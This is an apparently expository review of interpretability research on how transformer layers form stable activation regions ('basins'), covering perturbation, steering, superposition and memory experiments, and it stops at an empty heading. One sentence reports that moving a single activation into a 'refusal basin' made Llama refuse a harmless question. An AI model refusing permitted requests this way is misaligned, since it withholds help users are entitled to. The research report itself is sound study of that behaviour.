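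To find out which sublayers cause the plateau, an experimenter can freeze one kind at a time. The experimenter moves the activation from A to B while holding the output of every attention sublayer at its average over the path, then repeats this with the feedforward sublayers. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the feedforward sublayers removes the plateau, while freezing attention hardly affects it. Finlayson and colleagues, who map basins on circles and spheres, also attribute the effect mainly to feedforward sublayers. The plateaus don't seem to depend on the rescaling step, since they are almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large without it.

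A feedforward unit can produce a plateau because it is nonlinear. It contributes almost nothing until its input passes a threshold, so small changes below the threshold have little effect. Near a boundary, more units switch on or off over a given distance, and the sublayer's output is more sensitive to its input. The next layer receives activations that have moved away from the boundary and repeats the process.

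The freezing test may understate the role of attention. It moves only the activation at the last position, so attention always draws on the same earlier text. If a disturbance affected many positions, changes in what attention draws on could matter more.

### Whether the disturbance shrinks

A flat output curve could mean that the later layers remove a disturbance, or only that they keep it small compared with the jump at the boundary. Determining which requires tracking the disturbance from layer to layer.

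Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, did this in LLaMA-2-7B, a predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. They added random noise after one layer and, at every later layer, calculated

relative drift = length of the difference from the undisturbed activation ÷ length of the undisturbed activation

When the researchers added noise equal to 1% of the activation's length, the drift grew if they added it in an early layer but shrank if they added it in a middle or late one. When the noise was only 0.01%, the drift grew wherever they added it. The researchers therefore describe absorption as happening only to large disturbances.

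The relative drift shrinks partly because activations get longer from layer to layer. If a disturbance keeps a length of 1 while the activation grows from 100 to 200, the relative drift falls from 1% to 0.5% even though nothing has removed the disturbance. Jing and colleagues also report that the disturbed activation turns back towards the undisturbed one, but lengthening also reduces the angle between the two. Lengthening can't explain why the smaller noise behaves differently, however, because the activation lengthens just as much in both cases.

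Rounding might explain some of that difference. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring values in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for running language models, as about 0.0005 for numbers between 0.5 and 1. Noise of 0.01% is smaller than this. Jing and colleagues rule out numerical artefacts because absorption sets in smoothly as the noise grows. But a fixed amount of rounding error would also become less important smoothly, so this argument doesn't rule out rounding.

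*Chaos in reason* also reports that disturbances grow quickly in the first few layers, level off in the middle and shrink in the last ones. Jing and colleagues likewise found that early disturbances grow. This growth is compatible with plateaus, which researchers usually find by disturbing an early layer, because a disturbance can grow several times over and still be tiny next to the jump at a boundary. "Absorb" is therefore too strong for some plateaus, where later layers may only limit the disturbance's effect.

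A disturbance can also leave a trace at other positions before it fades at its own. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a concept vector to one of ten sentences in the prompt and asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify the sentence. The model was correct up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance, but did no better than chance when they added it beyond layer 8. They suggest that attention passes information about the disturbance to other positions before later layers weaken it, and that a late disturbance leaves too few layers for this to happen. An experiment that measures only the disturbed position would miss this trace.

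### Why crowded features need correction

One theory predicts that models correct errors because they represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property the model tracks, such as whether a text is in French. A space of 4,096 dimensions can fit only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call the use of these extra directions superposition.

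Overlap between feature directions causes interference. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. Suppose a text has 100 active features, each with strength 1, and the model reads a feature that is absent. The correct reading is 0, but the 100 small overlaps typically add up to an error of about 0.16, which can be positive or negative. If the next layer computes new features from such readings, it passes on their errors and adds interference of its own.

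Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that networks can compute with features stored in superposition. They study features that are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. In a straightforward construction, the error from interference between features may grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, they insert a correction layer after every computational layer, which doubles the depth. If the interference is small enough to begin with, a correction layer greatly reduces it while preserving the features. This works for up to roughly d^1.5 features in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

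Thresholds make such correction possible. If a layer treats readings below 0.5 as 0 and those above as 1, an error of 0.16 disappears. A disturbance of length 1 along a single feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1 and crosses the threshold. If the same length is spread evenly over 100 features that are nearly at right angles, each reading changes by only 0.1 and none crosses. The plateaus of a model with this kind of correction should therefore protect against random disturbances much better than against disturbances along a feature.

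The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. It also concerns networks without attention. Hänni and colleagues say that real features may not be sparse or binary, and they describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence for error correction.

### Pure directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific version of the prediction. If the model has a threshold for each feature, a disturbance along one feature should have more effect than an equally long disturbance split between two features.

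The researchers made candidate features for this from matched prompts. A language model generated at least 30 pairs that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and people checked them. The researchers then averaged the difference in activation within the pairs to get a "pure" direction for the concept, in this example gender. They made 33 directions: 14 for contrasts such as wealth, tense and sentiment, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They combined these into 318 pairs of directions that were nearly at right angles.

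The researchers rotated the activation at layer 2 towards one direction, a second direction, or a mixture of the two, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. They counted the plateau as broken when this change reached half the largest change that both directions could produce on their own. They took the median over 30 short web texts. When they also steered Gemma-2-9B, their main model, with the wealth and gender directions together, it continued a neutral opening with a story about a homeless woman. This suggests that the mixtures combine the concepts meaningfully.

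Their model of the response says that a disturbance's effect depends on

effective size = (|c₁|^p + |c₂|^p)^(1/p)

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of disturbance along the two directions, each measured in units of what it takes to break the plateau along that direction alone. This is the L^p norm of the pair (c₁, c₂). For p = 2 it is ordinary length.

An equal mixture with a length of 1 has c₁ = c₂ = 0.71. For p = 2, its effective size is 1, so it has the same effect as a pure direction of that length. For p = 4, its effective size is 0.84, so it has to be about 19% longer than a pure direction to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, only the larger of the two amounts matters, as it would if the thresholds were independent.

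With p = 2, a model can't be more sensitive to many features than to their mixtures. If it is equally sensitive to two directions at right angles, it is just as sensitive to every mixture of them. If it is more sensitive to one, it is also more sensitive to mixtures close to that one than to the other pure direction. A value of p above 2 removes this restriction and makes both pure directions stand out from their mixtures.

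Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimated p by fitting the breaking points of many mixtures. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Search for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
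| Main axes of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The differences between unrelated texts are the best control. They come from the same averaging procedure used for the contrasting prompts, but the paired texts share no concept, and p stays close to 2. This control avoids much of the trouble with the 2024 comparison. Directions found by searching for large effects are weaker evidence, because the search favours directions with larger effects than their neighbours.

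Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B also gave values above 2 for contrasting prompts, as did other layers, thresholds and ways of measuring the output. Across all these variations, the mean was between 2.24 and 2.63. Gemma-2-9B itself had plateaus, although it belongs to the family that Janiak and colleagues named as an exception.

The effect is consistent but small. With p at 2.4, an equal mixture has to be only about 6% longer than a pure direction to break the plateau. A network that responded linearly, without thresholds, could produce about the same gap if the effects of the two directions partly cancelled, with a cosine of −0.1 between them. This probably doesn't happen consistently across 318 pairs, especially since it is arbitrary whether the gender direction runs from male to female or the other way. Repeating the test with one direction reversed would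 settle the question, because cancellation would turn into reinforcement.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a small network whose features are known. The network removes noise from its input, and it has 1,024 hidden units and handles 4 to 16 times that many features. Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. Along random directions, it was 2. In Gemma, p likewise fell from about 2.4 to 2 as they turned the contrasting-prompt directions towards random ones.

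Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the values from language models are probably too low, because directions made from prompts only approximate the true features. That is plausible, but the small network has two layers, on-or-off features and an unusual nonlinear function that strongly suppresses small inputs. The researchers don't put much weight on the network's exact values.

The method rescales each direction by its own breaking point, so p does not measure how sensitive a model is to any one concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the direction with the largest effect on next-token probabilities had about 70 times the effect of the direction with the smallest. This difference may matter more than p in explaining why some concepts come up more easily than others, because the model responds to a smaller push in some directions than in others.

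### Do plateaus need superposition?

Any model that predicts text well may have plateaus, whether or not it uses superposition. If the same exam question follows different sets of worked examples, the activations will differ a little but the answer should stay the same, so a model that answers reliably has to be insensitive to such differences. Training doesn't require this insensitivity around artificial activations that never occur in real text. This would explain why Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations but not around random ones.

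A model can be more sensitive to some directions than others even without superposition. If it represents a feature along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random push of length 1 changes the feature's value by only about 0.016, while a push of the same length along that direction changes it by 1. The same difference would appear in a model with far fewer features than dimensions, where superposition is unnecessary.

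This objection explains why a good model should be insensitive to small changes, but not how its layers achieve this. The layers still need a mechanism, such as thresholds, to keep a small change from growing into a large one. That mechanism could reasonably be called error correction, even if the errors don't come from crowded features.

The L^p test addresses part of the objection. If a network only read features linearly, the length of its response would follow a p = 2 rule. A value of p above 2 therefore suggests a nonlinear process that treats pure directions differently from their mixtures, as long as the cancellation described above isn't responsible. Good behaviour on real text doesn't obviously predict such a value, and the controls rule out the possibility that any average of differences between texts would produce the same result.

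A value of p above 2 doesn't establish superposition. A network with two features, two dimensions and a separate threshold for each feature would also favour pure directions over mixtures, without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 concept directions, far fewer than the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-9B. Showing that the model privileges more features than it has dimensions would require finding thousands of such directions.

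Searching for directions with a high p may not be enough to find features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments and found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus could reflect general robustness learned in training, or a tendency of later layers to push activations back onto a curved surface where real activations lie. In that case, the layers would be correcting departures from the activations ordinary text produces, rather than errors in particular concepts.

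## The shape of basins and what steering does to them

If later layers push activations back towards the ones that ordinary text produces, the space around a real activation should have a different shape from the space around an artificial one. Finlayson and colleagues mapped the space around both kinds of activation in the open models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They then used the maps to steer Llama from English into Chinese, which connects basins more directly to the words a model produces than the earlier plateau studies did.

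### A circle through an activation

Finlayson and colleagues move an activation with the same rotation as in the GPT-2 experiments. Turning an activation x by an angle θ towards a unit vector u at right angles to it gives the point

γ(θ) = |x| × (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. A block f of one or more layers turns this point into an output η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). Following θ all the way round gives a closed loop of outputs, and the researchers take two readings from it:

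norm growth = |η(θ)| ÷ |x|

speed = |dη/dθ|

Norm growth is the factor by which the block lengthens the activation. Speed is how far the output moves per radian. Suppose x has a length of 10. Two points 1° apart on the circle are then 0.17 apart in distance. Their outputs are only 0.09 apart where the speed is 5, and 0.70 apart where it is 40. In general, the block multiplies a small gap by the speed divided by |x|. |x| is the same all the way round the circle, so the block compresses the circle most where the speed is lowest. Points end up closer together than they started only where the speed is below |x|, but a basin in the operational sense doesn't require this.

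They had first tried straight lines, but these were hard to interpret. An activation far along a line is very long, and each sublayer in these models works on a rescaled copy of it. The block therefore adds almost the same vector to every distant point on the line, whatever the shape of the space nearer the origin.

Scaling all activations to the same length seems to lose little information about concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared classifiers on seven language models and four sets of concepts. Classifiers trained on the scaled activations did nearly as well as those trained on the raw activations, and classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

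### Real and artificial activations

Finlayson and colleagues compared real activations, taken from random positions in random documents, with three kinds of artificial activation. The crudest kind had a random direction and a realistic length. To make the shuffled kind, they shuffled each coordinate separately across the real activations, so every coordinate kept its average and spread but the combinations were new. The Gaussian kind also kept the correlations between coordinates.

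At most intermediate layers, real activations lie in a region of modest norm growth surrounded by a region of high growth. Random directions fall outside the low-growth region, but shuffled and Gaussian activations fall inside it, so lying there doesn't distinguish real text from noise with matching statistics. However, real activations often lie at a small local peak in growth, while shuffled and Gaussian ones usually don't.

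At many layers the artificial activations even get shorter. This is surprising because each layer adds a vector to the activation, and a vector in a random direction would be almost at right angles to the activation and make it longer. An update of length 3 shortens an activation of length 10 only if the cosine between them is below −0.15, which is roughly ten times the size of the typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The layers must therefore add something that points against the artificial activations, as an attractor in a residual stream would require. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the layers correct the activations, since the update may shrink every part of them equally.

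Norm growth can separate real activations from artificial ones quite well. Finlayson and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real activation scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Against Gaussian activations, the best layer reached 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. AUROC depended heavily on the layer, falling to 0.555 at Llama's layer 31 and 0.478 at Qwen's layer 36.

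The researchers also followed artificial activations through later layers to see whether they became more like real ones. Their growth rates approached those of real activations. Activations with random directions grew very fast at first, then hardly at all, and then at close to the normal rate. In an example from layers 13 to 28 of Llama, an activation with a random direction moved into a low-growth region almost immediately, and a shuffled activation eventually reached a bump like those under real activations.

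Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. The bump is better evidence for that than the growth rates, which could converge without any correction. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10 makes it 41% longer, but adding the same vector at right angles to an activation of length 50 makes it only 2% longer. An artificial activation that grows very fast at first will therefore grow more slowly later. Even an activation that has come to behave like a real one may not correspond to any particular text or concept.

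### Barriers between activations

The results for speed are also mixed. On a circle in a random direction, speed is low around a real activation and peaks about 90° away on either side. But speed can also be low around artificial activations, and the speed at the activation itself doesn't distinguish real activations from artificial ones. If the block has only one layer, the whole speed curve doesn't distinguish them either.

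Real and artificial activations differ when the circle passes through two of them and the block has several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Two real activations each have their own slow stretch, with a fast barrier between them, while two artificial activations generally share one.

To check this, Finlayson and colleagues drew 128 new pairs of real activations and scored pairs by the height of the barrier, with zero for a shared stretch. The AUROC for telling real pairs from artificial ones was high in all three models:

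| Model | Against Gaussian pairs | Against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The Gaussian pairs are the more demanding control because they have the same mean and covariance as real activations. They are therefore about as far apart as real pairs, so distance alone can't explain the barriers. The barriers also show the stretching at the borders that any claim of several basins requires, which the experiments on clusters of prompts didn't test for.

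It is less clear what the barriers separate. Two random positions in two random documents usually differ in the current word, the likely next word, the subject and the style, and the layers might be separating any of these. Finlayson and colleagues mapped spheres through three random activations in OLMo and found the basins packed together in one hemisphere. If almost every activation has its own basin when compared with another random activation, many of these basins must belong to something narrower than a concept. The researchers expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie along a continuous surface.

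### Three languages on one map

The language maps come closer to showing basins for concepts. Finlayson and colleagues drew a sphere through one Llama activation at a time. One axis was the direction from English to Chinese, and the other was the part of the English-to-Greek direction at right angles to the first. They measured how much layers 16 to 19 stretched each small patch of the sphere.

The researchers made six of these maps, from two Wikipedia documents in each language. All six had three basins, and the activation always lay in the basin for its own language. The researchers built each sphere around only one real activation, so the other two basins can't have come from choosing other activations to put on the map. They appeared because the researchers moved in the direction of another language, which makes them better candidates for concept basins than the regions around random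 pairs.

The barriers form a T. The bar separates English, which has the largest basin, from Chinese and Greek, and the stem separates those two from each other. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model represents languages in a hierarchy that privileges English, its main training language.

But English could have the largest region just because it differs most from the other two languages. Suppose a model assigned every point on a flat map to the nearest of the three languages' average activations. These averages form a triangle. Far from its centre, each language's region would span 180° minus the triangle's angle at that language. If the angle at English were 30° and the other two were 75°, English would get 150° and the others 105° each. As Chinese and Greek moved closer together, the borders would approach a T shape. Replacing Greek with German might help settle this, because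 Chinese would then probably differ most from the other two. If English still had the largest basin, its share of the training text would be a more likely cause. For now, the claim depends on six slices through a 4,096-dimensional space in one model.

The basins match what the model would produce next. Finlayson and colleagues moved English and Chinese activations around a circle along the English-to-Chinese direction and recorded the most probable next token at each point. Points in the first basin led to English tokens, and points in the second led to Chinese tokens. They found a similar pair of basins for compliance and refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation of only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse.

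### Choosing how far to steer

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, the right distance depends on where the activation starts. In the toy map, adding 0.9 to a state at −0.7 moves it to 0.2, and it then continues to the attractor near 1. Adding 0.9 to a state at −0.95 moves it only to −0.05, and it then returns to where it started. In a language model, a fixed push could also overshoot the intended basin.

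Finlayson and colleagues used this idea to set the steering strength separately for each activation. They measured the speed along the English-to-Chinese circle and chose the strength that put the activation at the deepest speed minimum in the Chinese direction, up to a set maximum. If the only other minimum was in the opposite direction, which often meant the output was already Chinese, they didn't steer. If there was no other minimum, they used a fixed strength tuned beforehand.

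To get that fixed strength they used 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They tested all methods on 10,000 other tokens from English Wikipedia and on 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web text, without its Wikipedia pages. At each token they checked the script of the model's most probable next token. The results, in per cent, were:

| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, new text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, new text |
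|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| One tuned value | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Set by the basin | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Best value for each token | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

Punctuation and other tokens that belong to no particular language make up the rest. The bottom row is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the strength after seeing which one worked. Some non-Chinese output remains in that row because certain activations, mostly in the middle of a word, lead to an English token at any strength.

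The paper's headline 19% reduction in non-Chinese output on new text is a fall from 8.18% to 6.61%, or about 1.6 percentage points. On Wikipedia the fall is 0.6 points. Finding one good fixed steering strength had already cut non-Chinese output on new text from 18.74% to 8.18%, a much larger drop. The basin method closed 37% of the remaining gap to the upper limit on new text, but only 9% on Wikipedia.

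The differences are statistically significant, and the larger gain on new text is encouraging. A tuned strength fits the kind of text used to tune it, whereas the basin method takes a new measurement at every activation. Finlayson and colleagues call the method parameter-free, which is a slight exaggeration because it has a maximum strength and a tuned fallback, though they needed the fallback less than 0.5% of the time.

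The test is also narrow. It checks only a single next token and counts any Chinese character as a success, even one that makes no sense after the preceding text. The project was motivated by the fact that models stay coherent when researchers disturb them, but this test doesn't measure coherence.

### Would any adjustable strength have helped?

The basin method was compared only with fixed strengths, so the gain may come simply from varying the strength. Adding a vector of length 6 at right angles to an activation of length 8 turns the activation by 37°, while adding it at right angles to one of length 12 turns that activation by 27°. A rule that turned every activation by the same angle would correct for this difference without measuring any speeds, and it might capture some of the same improvement. Comparing the two rules would show how much the basins contribute.

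There are also theoretical reasons to expect that the best strength depends on the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model that turns a steered activation straight into logits. It has no later layers, so it can't have basins in the sense used here. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, which softmax ignores, steering with strength α changes a token's logit by

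α × M

where M measures how much more probable the token is after texts about the target concept than after the comparison texts, on a logarithmic scale. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average goes up as α grows. It eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M, so most tokens become more probable up to some strength and then less probable.

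For example, suppose an English token has M = 0 and a probability of 90%, one Chinese token has M = 2 and a probability of 9%, and another has M = 3 and a probability of 1%. As α increases, the first Chinese token's probability peaks at about 52% when α is 1.7, then falls as the second's continues to rise. If the text makes English more certain, so that the three tokens start at 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, the peak moves to an α of about 2.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering strength should depend on the prompt, and they tested their predictions on eleven language models.

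This doesn't fully explain the Chinese result. In their simplified model, the total probability of the target concept's tokens always rises with the steering strength α. In the example, the two Chinese tokens together reach 84% at a strength of 1.7 and 99% at 3. Finlayson and colleagues counted all Chinese tokens together, so by this theory they could have steered harder. In real models that doesn't work, because a sufficiently long steering vector outweighs the rest of the activation and the output degrades. Basins could explain where the useful range of steering strengths ends, but a model could also have such a range without them.

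### Do basins choose the language?

Even if landing in a basin is the best way to steer, the model may not use basins to choose a language without steering. Speed barriers and changes in output are likely to coincide even if it doesn't. If the prediction switches from English to Chinese somewhere along a circle, the activations that lead to it must also change somewhere, and a sharp switch will tend to appear as a fast stretch. Steering to the slowest point may then work because it keeps the activation away from the switch. Speed would then be a useful guide to the border between two outputs, whether or not the basins on either side attract activations.

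Finlayson and colleagues moved activations across fixed barriers. A stronger experiment would change the basins themselves. For example, researchers could alter the feedforward sublayers to move the barrier towards the English side, keep everything else as similar as possible, and test whether ordinary mixed-language text switched to Chinese more often.

Steering can also mislead researchers about what a direction represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a vector constructed to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. (The paper uses "answer basin" differently from this report, to mean the set of all continuations that give the same answer.) The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong, so it seems to have amplified the model's existing preference. This is less of a worry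 for Chinese, because a model continuing English text has little preference for Chinese characters to amplify. It is a bigger worry for concepts such as correctness, where the model usually leans towards one answer before steering.

Context may matter too. Finlayson and colleagues removed the context when they measured the main norm-growth profiles and the curves that match basins to English and Chinese output. The norm-growth profiles look similar with the context in place. But in a normal English text, attention keeps bringing in information from English words, which could pull a steered activation back towards English or move the border between the languages.

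The named basins also correspond to unusually broad properties. Whether a text is in Chinese affects nearly every token that follows, and refusing a request changes the whole reply. A concept such as the sea affects only a few scattered words, so there may be much less need for later layers to keep it distinct from its neighbours.

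## How training writes basins into the weights

Training must create these regions, since Janiak and colleagues found almost no plateaus in models with random weights. Language models learn by gradient descent. The model predicts the next token of a text, and each weight then moves slightly in the direction that makes the actual token more probable. This procedure does not directly optimize for basins, but it produces associations between words within the first training steps. These associations are the simplest example of how text changes the weights.

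### From word pairs to weights

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what the first steps do to a transformer that has attention sublayers but no feedforward ones. Its weights start at or near zero, so it gives each of the V words in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. After one step with learning rate η, the weight that leads directly from word i to next word j is about

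η × (share of positions where j follows i − share of positions with i ÷ V)

Suppose the vocabulary has 3,000 words, "red" makes up 0.1% of the text, and "ball" follows it a tenth of the time. The first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000033, so the push from "red" towards "ball" is about 300 times as strong as the push away from each word that never follows "red".

Associations between words further apart take longer to form. Early in training, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrices (which determine what attention carries from one position to another) grow roughly with the square of that number, and the attention weights with its fourth power. The slower-growing weights get a useful signal only after the faster-growing ones have started to grow. The value matrices reflect which words tend to appear anywhere earlier in a text. In TinyStories,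 a collection of simple children's stories, this links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat". Another statistic links words that follow the same words, so "happy" goes with "excited" but also with "sad". This association isn't enough to represent happiness, because it doesn't separate "happy" from its opposite.

To check the theory, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories and compared its weights with those the theory predicted. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 at the end. But even the model trained at the higher rate learned little. Its loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with feedforward sublayers, the activations also matched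 the predicted associations early in training but then drifted away from them, starting in the earlier layers.

### Why an association isn't yet a basin

Each training step leaves a trace in the weights that one can write down exactly. For a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix, gradient descent adds a correction at every step, so after training

output for x = W₀x + sum over training steps t of (xₜ · x) × eₜ

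where W₀ is the starting matrix, xₜ is the input that the layer received at step t, and eₜ is the correction made then. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to express any such layer through its training examples. Each example acts as a stored key, xₜ, with a stored value, eₜ, and a new input calls up the values whose keys it resembles.

The associations can share one matrix as long as their keys are nearly at right angles. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix built from one term for every pair of words. Multiplying it by the embedding of "red" returns the scores of all the words that can follow "red", plus a small error because the embeddings of other words overlap slightly with that of "red".

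A layer like this can't produce a plateau by itself, because doubling a disturbance doubles its effect on the output. The associations therefore have to pass through something nonlinear. In a transformer, the main candidates are the thresholds in the feedforward sublayers and the softmax in attention.

### Feedforward sublayers as memories

The idea that feedforward sublayers store patterns and responses comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 units per layer. Each unit has a key, which detects a pattern, and a value, which is the vector the unit contributes. For each of 160 units, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly, and graduate students then looked for patterns in those passages.

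The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the later layers, more were based on meaning, such as passages about television shows. The standard was lenient, though, since three of the 25 passages were enough to count as a pattern. Also, only one student judged each unit.

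The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output matrix to see which word scored highest, then checked whether that word came next in the passage that activated the unit most. It almost never did in the first ten layers, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the later ones. They compare this with 0.0004% for a random word. A fairer baseline would pick words in proportion to their frequency, and might reach about 1% because words like "the" and "of" are so common. Later values probably do favour suitable words, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

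These memories also work in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single unit. So we shouldn't expect to find the basin for a concept in one unit.

This kind of memory also differs from an attractor in what it outputs. A Hopfield network given a damaged pattern returns the pattern itself, so a second step starts closer to the stored state. A feedforward unit returns something other than the pattern it matched, often information about the next word. For such units to form a basin, the values written by one layer would have to make the activation match suitable keys in later layers, and the thresholds would have to remove differences between the starting activations. Training can produce these conditions, but they don't follow from a feedforward sublayer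 being a memory.

### Attention as one Hopfield update

Attention has a closer mathematical link to attractors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a Hopfield network whose states are ordinary vectors rather than lists of +1 and −1. If the columns of X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, one update is

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The network scores how well its current state matches each stored pattern, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and moves the state to the weighted average of the patterns. β controls how strongly the best match dominates that average.

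In an example with three stored patterns of length 1 at right angles to one another, a state's matches with them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 10, the weights are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 after one update, and the first weight exceeds 0.999 after two. With β = 1, the weights are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 after one update, and further updates bring all three towards 1/3. The patterns therefore have separate basins at β = 10 but share a single attractor at β = 1.

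How well a pattern stands apart also matters. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern xᵢ as

Δᵢ = xᵢ · xᵢ − the largest xᵢ · xⱼ among the other patterns

For a state that starts close enough to xᵢ, the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as β × Δᵢ grows, and one update is usually enough to retrieve the pattern. If no pattern is well separated from the others, the state moves to the average of all of them. If several patterns are similar to one another but differ from the rest, the state can settle near the average of that group. This last case is the theory's closest equivalent to a basin for a concept, because many items share one stable state.

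With suitable learned matrices for comparing tokens, this update gives the same weights as attention in a transformer. Ramsauer and colleagues used this link to classify the attention heads of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, by how many tokens made up 90% of each head's attention. For many heads in the early layers, it took more than half of the tokens in the text. For most heads in the last layers, it took between 1/32 and 1/8 of them, which the researchers interpret as averaging over groups of tokens.

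But attention makes a single update instead of repeating it until the result settles. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that this update fully matches a Hopfield network's only if the attention head's learned matrices leave vectors unchanged. In a real transformer, a value matrix transforms the result, the model adds it to the old activation, and the next layer uses different matrices. The stored patterns also come from the current text, so this kind of retrieval acts as working memory rather than memory stored in the weights.

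### Teaching a model 1,600 codes

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct facts it could not have known, to compare the two kinds of memory directly. They invented 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599, and gave each a random five-digit code. The model has 36 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained adapters, which add a small correction to chosen matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so adapting a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix means training 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. One adapter changed the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights. Another changed the value matrices, a third changed the feedforward sublayers, and a fourth changed all of these.

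The researchers trained every adapter in two ways. In the first, the question was always "Q: What is E000000's code? A:", and only the entity changed. In the second, they drew the wording from 53 templates, replaced some words with synonyms, and sometimes put an irrelevant sentence in front. They then tested whether the model could recall a trained code and whether it could read a code from the prompt.

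| Adapter | Reads from context, 1 template | Reads from context, 53 templates | Recalls code, 53 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 99.5% | 95% | 12% |
| Value | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feedforward | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 30% | 0% | 100% |

With one training template, every adapter recalled all the tested codes when the question matched the template exactly. When the researchers reordered the words or gave only the entity's name, recall fell to zero. With 53 templates, the feedforward adapter recalled the codes however the question was worded, but the model no longer read codes from the prompt.

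Liang and colleagues conclude that feedforward weights form the basins and query-key weights only direct attention. The feedforward adapter also learned all 1,600 codes faster, in 8,260 training steps compared with 30,620 for the query-key adapter. This fits the plateau experiments, in which freezing the feedforward sublayers removed the plateau. However, the feedforward adapter had several times as many trainable parameters as the query-key adapter, because the feedforward sublayers have more and larger matrices. A query-key adapter of equal size might recall more than 12%.

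The reading scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. In the table, an answer is correct if it contains the right code. If it must be the code alone, the single-template scores become 0% for the query-key adapter, 3.5% for the value adapter and 34.5% for the feedforward adapter, which reverses their order. The lenient count makes more sense here, because a model can read the code correctly and still add extra words. But even the lenient count gives no credit for partly correct answers. In the sample answers, the feedforward adapter turned 93810 into 93819 and 24592 into 24599. The model had evidently read most of each code, so 39% understates how much of its reading ability survived.

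### What varied repetition changes

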